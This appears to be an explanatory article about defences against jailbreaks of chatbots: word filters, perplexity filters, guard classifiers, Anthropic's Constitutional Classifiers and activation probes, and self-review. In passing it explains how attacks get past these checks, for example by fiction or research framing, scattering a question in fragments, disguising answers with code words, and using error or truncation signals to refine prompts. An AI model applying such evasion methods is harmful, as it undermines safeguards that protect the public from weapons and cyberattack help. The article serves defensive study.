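# Prompt filters, self-review and refusal training as defences against jailbreaks

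## Jailbreaks and where a defence can act

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers set rules that forbid the models from helping with some requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent or code for breaking into a hospital's network. A model refuses when it declines to answer a forbidden request. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give an answer it would normally refuse. To stop jailbreaks, developers filter prompts and answers, have models check their own answers, and train models to recognise attempts to extract refused content.

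A model can have knowledge that it normally withholds, because developers train it in stages. It first learns to predict an enormous body of text, including text about chemistry and computer security. Later training, partly on examples of refusing, shapes how it responds to people. This makes the model likely to refuse a forbidden request, but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned earlier. Developers often want to keep that knowledge anyway, because the same facts can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

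A model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it if asked again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, older model from Meta, on 50 harmful requests in plain words, with no jailbreak. The model gave no harmful answers when asked each request once. When it was asked each one 100 times, with the ordinary randomness that makes a chatbot's answers vary, an automated check judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. A rough manual reading put the figure at about 42%. The paper suggests that refusal training may be "probabilistic suppression", which lowers the odds of a harmful answer without excluding it. This is offered as a hypothesis about behaviour, not as direct evidence of what the model's parameters retain.

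Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company has sold under two names. Both versions have its hacking skill, but the public got Fable 5, which has safeguards, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which has the safeguards lifted in some areas.

In a jailbreak the user is the adversary. That separates it from the attack most people mean by prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and a third party has hidden instructions in a web page or document that the model will process. The terms overlap: Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, call jailbreaking "direct" prompt injection and the hidden-document kind "indirect". Both exploit the same weakness, since a model receives the developer's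 instructions, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of text. The defences differ, though. Against a poisoned document, a developer can mark off the untrusted part and tell the model to treat it as data. In a jailbreak the whole message is the attack. When Bayoumi and colleagues tried a defence designed for injection on the model Qwen2.5-7B, attackers succeeded on 34.0% of requests, exactly as often as with no defence. (The same method did lower the figure on a Llama model, from 21.7% to 12.3%.)

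### One request through a chat system

When a user sends a question to a chat service, the service combines it with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model reads the combined text and generates an answer, which the service may stream to the screen as it is produced. A defence can act on the prompt, inside the model, or on the answer. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies, divides defences in much the same way.

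The usual defence at the prompt stage is an input filter, which checks the user's prompt before the model answers. The filter can be as crude as a list of banned words, but more often it is a guard classifier, a separate model trained to score prompts or answers as allowed or forbidden. Some defences rewrite the prompt instead of blocking it, for instance by adding a reminder of the safety rules after the user's text.

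The main defence inside the model is refusal training. Researchers have also built detectors that check the model's internal computations for signs of an attack.

An output filter checks the answer before or while the user sees it. A guard classifier that does this by reading the answer together with the prompt that produced it is an exchange classifier. Self-review means asking the model that wrote an answer, or another copy of it, whether the answer is harmful. Bayoumi and colleagues point out that checking the answer in a fresh context removes the attacker's persuasive wording, so it can't sway the check. However, the attacker can still ask for the answer in a form that the check fails to recognise. Hong and colleagues note that when a model can also run code or send messages, a check on the output comes too late to undo an action already taken.

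What the user sees depends on which defence acted. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters on its cloud service, the service returns an error when the filter blocks a prompt. If the filter catches the answer, the service normally withholds the text or, when streaming, stops partway through. A model's own refusal looks like any other reply, except that it politely declines to help. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how, when a classifier interrupts an answer, the system also gives software developers the category of the violation, such as "cyber", and a short explanation.

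A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the instructions for its testing software, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, specifies that the fallback is triggered only when a safety classifier declines a request, not when the model itself writes a refusal.

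These signals help honest users understand why a harmless question failed, but they also help attackers. If the prompt returns an error, the attacker knows to reword it. A refusal in prose suggests that the prompt passed the input filter and the model itself declined. An answer that breaks off halfway is even more useful to the attacker, because it shows that the model had begun to comply and only the last check stopped it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker can keep it. If the response includes a category label, the attacker also learns which subject to disguise.

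For a small model, hiding the messages to prevent this leakage does much less than one might hope, and the number of attempts an attacker can make matters more. Bayoumi and colleagues ran a version of their attack in which the attacking program never saw the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. Within ten attempts, it still beat their strongest defence on 41 of 100 requests on the Qwen model. One response is to charge for attempts. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including those on biology, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

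### Two kinds of error

A filter can let a forbidden request through, which is a missed attack (a false negative), or cause a harmless request to be blocked or refused, which is a false refusal (a false positive). A guard classifier typically gives each request a score, and the filter blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. The table below uses invented scores between 0 and 1 for eight requests.

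| Request | Status | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a recipe to metric units | harmless | 0.02 | passes | passes | passes |
| Explain how vaccines work | harmless | 0.25 | passes | passes | passes |
| Interpret a toxicology report | harmless | 0.40 | passes | passes | blocked |
| Say at what dose a medicine becomes dangerous | harmless | 0.55 | passes | blocked | blocked |
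| Summarise the history of a nerve-gas attack | harmless | 0.75 | passes | blocked | blocked |
| Make a poison, disguised as fiction | forbidden | 0.35 | passes | passes | blocked |
| Make a poison, disguised as research | forbidden | 0.60 | passes | blocked | blocked |
| Make a poison, asked outright | forbidden | 0.95 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks no harmless requests but misses two of the three forbidden ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the misses to one but blocks two harmless requests. At 0.3, the filter blocks all three forbidden requests, but also three of the five harmless ones. No threshold gets all eight right, because the forbidden request framed as fiction scores lower than an honest question about a toxicology report. A jailbreak aimed at the filter tries to lower a request's score in this way.

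The trade-off between catching forbidden requests and allowing harmless ones is worse in real traffic, because harmless requests vastly outnumber forbidden ones. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a filter that catches every forbidden request and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will block about 100 harmless requests for each forbidden one.

Developers choose their position on this scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones slip past, and says the company made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Bayoumi and colleagues encountered the opposite risk when, to spare ordinary users, their first design applied its defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those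 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks.

A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, which moving the threshold cannot do. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, and that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses.

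### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack or defence by the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. If testers try 50 requests up to ten times each and get at least one harmful answer for 20 of the requests, the rate is 40%, even though most individual attempts failed.

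An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which p is 1%, so the same attack has a 1% chance of success with one attempt and about a 60% chance with 90.

Some published comparisons contain this error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for a rival. The first figure was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second was based on a single answer. They also took 160 unmodified requests from another study and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 at a very high randomness setting. The success rate was 83% without any jailbreak.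 In the original study, most of the jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model, although the two studies judged success slightly differently.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the grader, the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have little training text. The success rate was 96.0% when a simple program counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers checked had only translated the request back into English.

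Using the same grader throughout does not solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both truly fail on half of the requests and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The grader's errors lean towards "harmful" on one system and "harmless" on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system wrongly looks clearly safer.

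The choice of requests can also distort a model's score. The 160 "harmful" requests in that second study included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests under political activities. A model that answers such questions gets a bad score even though it has done nothing wrong. Scores can also make a weak model look too safe, because many attacks scramble or encode a request and the model may fail to decode it. This failure explains part of the apparent safety of the small models that Hong and colleagues could run with full access. In 20.3% of cases, those models answered the plain request harmfully but did not give a harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it, against 4.2% for models that could be reached only through an outside interface.

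Measured protection also depends on the kind of test. A static test uses a fixed set of prompts written without regard to the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps revising the prompt in response to the defence. Red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a defence to measure or improve it, can involve either.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A success rate averages over requests, so it may not show how many questions a single method works on. A narrow jailbreak works on only a few forbidden questions, while a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a domain, such as biological weapons. An attacker who needs answers to twenty connected questions gets little from a jailbreak that works on one of them, and would have to find a new one for each step. Breadth is one of four criteria in Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity, along with the capability an attacker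 gains, the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily others can find the technique.

Anthropic also defines a "minor" jailbreak, which is less serious than a narrow harmful one. It gets a response to a request that the classifiers should have blocked, but that lies in the safety margin and was probably harmless anyway. People can therefore disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of having broken Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something such as bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. That standard is much stricter than getting an answer the model would normally refuse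 to give. By the end of the month Anthropic had stated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and in the same post it predicted many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

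## Filters on prompts and answers

Filters range from simple lists of forbidden words to elaborate classifiers like those that guard Fable 5. Simple filters check how a message is worded, which takes almost no computation, but developers care about what the message means. Most of the work on filters has gone into making them judge meaning better without making every answer slow and expensive.

### Word lists

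A word filter first normalises the text, so that different ways of typing a word come out the same. It converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and stray spaces, and replaces look-alike characters, such as a zero used in place of the letter O. It then searches the text for each entry on its list and blocks the message if it finds one. The method is fast, and anyone who can read the list can tell why the filter blocked a message.

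Suppose a bakery wants its chatbot to keep its lemon cake recipe secret, and the developer bans the word "cake". The filter now blocks customers who ask whether the shop has a cake without nuts. If it matches parts of words, it also blocks someone asking how to get caked mud off a doormat. Yet it allows a request for the "lemon sponge" recipe, or the same request in French using "gâteau". It also allows a customer to ask how long to beat the butter and sugar, then in later messages how much lemon to add and how hot the oven should be. Each question is reasonable in a bakery and contains no banned word, but together the answers reveal the recipe. The developer could add "sponge", "gâteau", "butter" and "oven" to the list, but the chatbot would then be of little use to customers buying cakes.

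OpenAI ran into the limits of this method in late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, erased what it had written and displayed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five other names that triggered it. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Ars Technica thought the other names were probably blocked because of similar complaints. Blocking a name prevents a chatbot from making true statements about that person as well as false ones. OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David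 Mayer's name, and it lifted the block.

The filter seems to have matched exact spellings, since IFLScience got ChatGPT to repeat "David Meyer". But 404 Media reported that the error appeared even when users spelt the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. A filter on answers would behave this way, because the reply would contain the banned name however the user phrased the request.

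The filter mostly caused problems for people who were not attempting a jailbreak. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that the name in faint type inside an image was enough to end a chat, so a third party could use the filter to cut off someone else's conversation. The names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, because the block was part of ChatGPT and the models themselves could write the names.

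### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a prompt is to a language model, rather than checking it against a list, and blocks prompts that are too unpredictable. Researchers took up the idea in 2023, after Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The strings it found looked like gibberish.

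Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}))

where p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) is the probability that the model assigned to each token, given the ones before it, and the sum runs over all T tokens. The result can be read as the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among at each step. If it gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives some values from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" scores about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237, but "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. A single typing slip raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does.

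This makes the filter very good at catching Zou's strings. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used the program to generate 1,407 attack prompts, and nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so their filter passed all of those requests by design. It still caught practically every machine-made attack on five small models. A perplexity filter set this way removes only the gibberish that would defeat the model's refusal training, and leaves that training to handle harmful requests in ordinary English.

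Fluent jailbreaks pass for the same reason. Alon and Kamfonas's best detector caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in their test data but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people wrote. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for attacks hidden in emails, with a filter that worked extremely well against unreadable text but poorly against readable text.

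Many harmless prompts also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found this with program code, mathematics, misspelt English, foreign words and very short messages, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. They solved much of the problem by training their detector on length as well as perplexity, since Zou's strings make a prompt long while the harmless prompts with the highest scores are mostly short. Jain and colleagues, who used perplexity alone, wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions. A version that scored the text in chunks of ten tokens, so that a long normal passage could not dilute a short stretch of gibberish, flagged 9%. They considered this too many to refuse and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead.

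An attacker who knows about the filter can set the search program to look for strings that are both effective and fluent. When Jain and colleagues tried this, nearly all the attacks passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the filter that checked text in chunks, and giving fluency more weight made the attack useless. That result depended on the search programs of 2023. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) looked at 21 examples from a different attack program, BEAST, and found that the attack had raised average perplexity in only nine. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't face this problem, because their prompts are already fluent.

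### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier can respond to meaning because it is usually a language model retrained to classify text instead of answering it. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is an early and widely copied example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it from Llama 2-7B, the smallest model in its family, to keep running costs low.

Each prompt to Llama Guard contains an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a policy with a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation so far, and the required format for the verdict. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the numbers of the violated categories. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word serves as a score, which a developer can compare with a threshold.

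Llama Guard classifies prompts and answers as separate tasks because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct label is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the answer, because the answer counts as criminal planning.

To train Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a collection that Anthropic had gathered for research on harmlessness. They had a Llama model write a mixture of cooperative and refusing answers, and Meta's in-house red team labelled every prompt and answer. This produced 13,997 examples, three-quarters of which they used for training. In some copies of the examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". That taught the model to apply whatever policy it received, so a developer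 can substitute a different one without retraining. However, *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents a rival guard for user-written rules, says that Llama Guard adapts poorly to subjects outside toxic language. Llama Guard's data also included only 166 prompts under "Guns & Illegal Weapons", a category that covers explosives and chemical and biological agents as well.

Later guards mostly keep this structure and use much more data. The newest guard listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, is YuFeng-XGuard, with 2.8 million training examples, 200 times as many as the first Llama Guard. People can't label that much data by hand, so other models do most of the work. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the process in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team had models write prompts for each forbidden category. Some prompts came in pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making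 a bomb and another about making a cake, to keep the classifier from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger. Models with refusal training rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from a model without it. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, using a small set of human-labelled examples as a reference.

The Qwen team also translated its examples into 15 more languages, because some guards, like an English word list, miss harmful prompts in other languages. On one test of harmful prompts, an older guard called WildGuard had an F1 score of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The largest Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic.

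Even a classifier that understood everything would still need someone to decide where the line is. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial". To find examples for it, the team trained one lenient and one strict classifier and collected the cases on which they disagreed. Developers can then treat controversial prompts as safe or unsafe. On a test set with strict labels, called Aegis, treating them as unsafe gave the largest model a score of 91.4, against 76.0 for treating them as safe. On a more permissive set from OpenAI the order reversed, with 68.8 for the strict setting and 81.3 for the lenient one. A guard with one fixed line would have done badly on one of these sets however well it had learned that line. (*ExpGuard* (2026) describes a cruder solution in Aegis-Guard, which comes in separate "Defensive" and "Permissive" versions.)

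The Qwen team found that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label answers. The team attributes this to borderline prompts, which some sets label safe on the assumption that the model will answer responsibly, while others label them unsafe. This is a good reason to check answers. A question about poisons may come from a novelist or a poisoner, and a filter can't distinguish between them, but it can at least check whether the reply contains instructions.

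Some recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to *GSPR* (2025), GuardReasoner learned from 460,000 reasoning steps written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas RSafe started from about 10,000 labelled examples and learned by trial and error. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models that anyone can download. The developer supplies a written policy along with the text to be checked, and can read the model's reasoning to see how it applied the policy. OpenAI contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which have to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

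OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one of these models reasoning from a policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning. To save time and computing power in areas such as biology and self-harm, it runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the content they flag.

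### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers have a narrower purpose than Llama Guard. Anthropic built them to stop universal jailbreaks that would give a non-expert detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained them on synthetic data, which language models wrote from a set of rules (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

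The rules, or "constitution", are in plain language and list what to allow as well as what to block. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed categories essential for limiting false refusals. As with Qwen's bombs and cakes, a classifier trained on chemistry only through harmful examples may learn to block chemistry in general.

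To turn the rules into training data, the researchers used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote prompts for each category, then both harmful and harmless answers to each prompt, and another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers then added altered copies of these examples. Some were translations or paraphrases, and others imitated known jailbreaks or combined several changes. The researchers also gave a model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and had it devise new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns. Finally, they added a large pool of harmless prompts and answers from contractors. When a new danger or kind of attack appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate fresh data and retrain.

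The system has two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the main model answers. It learned to block forbidden questions and also prompts that ask for an encoded answer, which a classifier that reads only the answer might be unable to interpret.

The output classifier has a harder task because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, but most earlier guards need the complete text. After every token, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier uses the text so far to score the estimated likelihood that the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

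In training, the researchers had a label only for each complete answer, y, equal to 1 if it was harmful and 0 if not. They penalised the classifier for the gap between that label and its estimate at every point along the way. If p_n is the estimate after n tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is

λ · L_next + Σ L_BCE(y, p_n)

with the sum running over every token of the answer. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p_n for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_n) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. L_next is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier close to its origins as a language model, and λ sets how much it counts.

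This training doesn't match how the filter works in use. If the scores for an answer run 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, a threshold of 0.8 stops the answer at the second token, so the low third score has no effect. The researchers therefore wanted p_n to be the highest score so far instead of the current one. But training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the one token that produced it. They started with the current score and moved gradually to the highest, finishing the shift three-quarters of the way through training.

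The two thresholds have to work together, so Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false refusals within fixed limits. One limit allowed the refusal rate on harmless conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to rise by at most half a percentage point.

In the 2025 paper, paid red-teamers attacked a prototype whose classifiers were made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the later version, the researchers wrote many more allowed categories, reset the thresholds and made the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. This version added very few refusals and increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%, but the red-teamers had not tested it. The researchers also found that larger classifiers,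 more training data and more kinds of alteration generally helped the system catch more jailbreaks.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

When Anthropic tested this design further, it found that attackers could exploit the fact that the prompt and the answer were checked separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that did this. A reconstruction attack scatters a forbidden question in harmless-looking fragments through a longer text, such as a computer program, and has the model piece them together. The input classifier misses the question because it does not appear whole in the prompt. An output obfuscation attack has the model disguise its answer, in Anthropic's example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Read alone, such an answer seems to be about cooking, and only the prompt reveals what the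 words stand for.

These disguises can make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this general kind on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. An attacker may therefore get bad advice, but the difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that further searching would find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

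Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This lets the classifier process code words in the answer alongside the text that defined them, and a scattered question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. The researchers ran their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, without training a new one. Paid red-teamers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt as with the separate classifiers.

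The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a model the size of Haiku now read every answer, a job a smaller model had done before. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put another exchange classifier, about a third of the size, in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier reads everything, and the large one reads only what the small one flags, which was about 10% of traffic. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without any user noticing, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

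Most of the remaining compute went to the first stage because the small classifier reads all the traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33, and the large one adds 0.1 by reading a tenth of the traffic. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total, which matches the share the paper reports. The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as the single exchange classifier, which leaves roughly a twofold saving for the cascade.

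The weak point of a cascade, as of Bayoumi and colleagues' first design, is that nothing rechecks what the first stage has passed. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. By their account, their first stage screens for attempted jailbreaks, while OpenAI's screens for a subject such as biology.

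### Probes on the model's activations

With the first stage taking up most of the cost, the next saving had to come from there. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token. Normally the system discards them once it has chosen the next token. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, so it can use work that the main model has already done. At token t it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

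p = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token. W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant; both are learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b to get the logit. The sigmoid function, σ, converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 becoming 0.5.

A probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

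A probe that judges every token separately is jumpy, because one odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer and set off the filter. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the logit over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to M − 1

They found that a window of M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all sixteen is about −1.4, which gives 20%, and the answer continues. If all sixteen tokens had a logit of 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 88%. Averaging therefore favours steady evidence over a single spike. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, a running average that each new token shifts slightly. This works similarly but requires storing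 only one number.

The researchers also changed the probe's training. Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns to making a weapon. The opening is then labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and if training penalises every token equally, the probe learns to score it at 50% in both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z̄_t/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so it can score the opening as harmless without being penalised for what follows. A confident alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily, because in use a single alarm ends the answer. This method did better than the highest-score-so-far method of 2025.

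On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, a probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed the small classifier from the cascade and almost matched the large one, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The best results came from averaging the probe's logit with that of a separate classifier, which helped because the two tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, but they report that an equal-weight average did nearly as well.

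Anthropic argues that a probe is also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal states. The comparison on recorded exchanges can't test this, because nobody in those exchanges was trying to fool the probe. The paid red-teaming of the finished system is stronger evidence, since it found serious jailbreaks at a lower rate than for any earlier design.

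In that system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an exchange sent to the classifier is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table shows how much computation Cunningham and colleagues report for each design, on a scale where their own version of the 2025 design is 100.

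| System | First check | Second check | Share of traffic sent to second check | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | prompt and answer, each alone | none | – | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | answer together with prompt | none | – | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | small exchange classifier | larger exchange classifier | about 10% | 27.8 |
| Production system | linear probe | probe and exchange classifier combined | about 5.5% | 3.5 |

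The production system uses over 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the first cascade. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% it reported for the 2025 design. A company that rents a model through an outside interface can't copy this approach on its own, because a probe needs the model's activations and the interface normally returns only text. It can still put a separate guard classifier around the model, but that takes more computing.

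## A model reviewing its own answers

A company that only rents its model can use self-review, unlike a probe, and needs no training data or second model to do so. Self-review can work because a model drawn into giving a bad answer may still recognise it as bad when it reads the answer without the conversation that led to it. Reviewing is also a simpler task than answering, since the model only has to identify what the text contains and doesn't have to weigh being helpful against refusing.

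Suppose the bakery with the secret lemon cake recipe adds self-review to its chatbot. A user asks for a bedtime story in which an old baker teaches her granddaughter to make the shop's lemon cake, with every detail right. The model drafts a story that includes the weight of the butter, the number of lemons and the oven temperature. The service holds the draft back, opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in the story and asks, "Does this text reveal the quantities or the method for our lemon cake? Answer yes or no." The new conversation doesn't include the user's request. The model answers yes, and ordinary code reads the answer and sends the user a polite refusal. If the story had mentioned only the smell of lemons, the model would have answered no and the service would have released the story.

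### Designs from 2023 to 2025

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested this basic form on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model judged its own answers in a new context. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its harmful answers and raised no false alarms. Llama 2 also caught 98% but flagged 9% of its harmless answers. That share rose to 42% when the review question came before the answer instead of after it, and the flagged answers included an explanation of how to open a spreadsheet.

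Both models are now outdated, and the test was easy even then. The researchers picked out explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, none of which had been written to deceive a reviewer. The claim that the method cuts attack success to "virtually 0" therefore applies only to blatant cases. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested the same method as a baseline against seven kinds of jailbreak, and the attacks succeeded on average 25% of the time on one model and 7% on another. About half of the successes on each model came from a single attack that presents the request as a programming task. That attack succeeded 86% of the time on the first model and 26% on the second.

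Self-Guard (2023) trains a model to review its own answers. The model first learns to tell harmful text from harmless text, then learns to end every answer with a tag saying which it is. A simple program withholds answers tagged harmful and removes the tag from the rest. This avoids a second call to the model, but only someone who can retrain the model can use it. The model also writes the tag while the jailbreak is still in its context, so Self-Guard lacks an advantage of LLM Self Defense, which reviews the answer without the jailbreak.

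*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that reviews the prompt instead of the answer, in effect using the model it protects as an input filter. The service sends the prompt to two copies of the model at once. One copy answers as usual, but the service holds back its text while the other copy checks the prompt for anything that breaks the rules. If the checking copy replies "No", the service releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the offending part.

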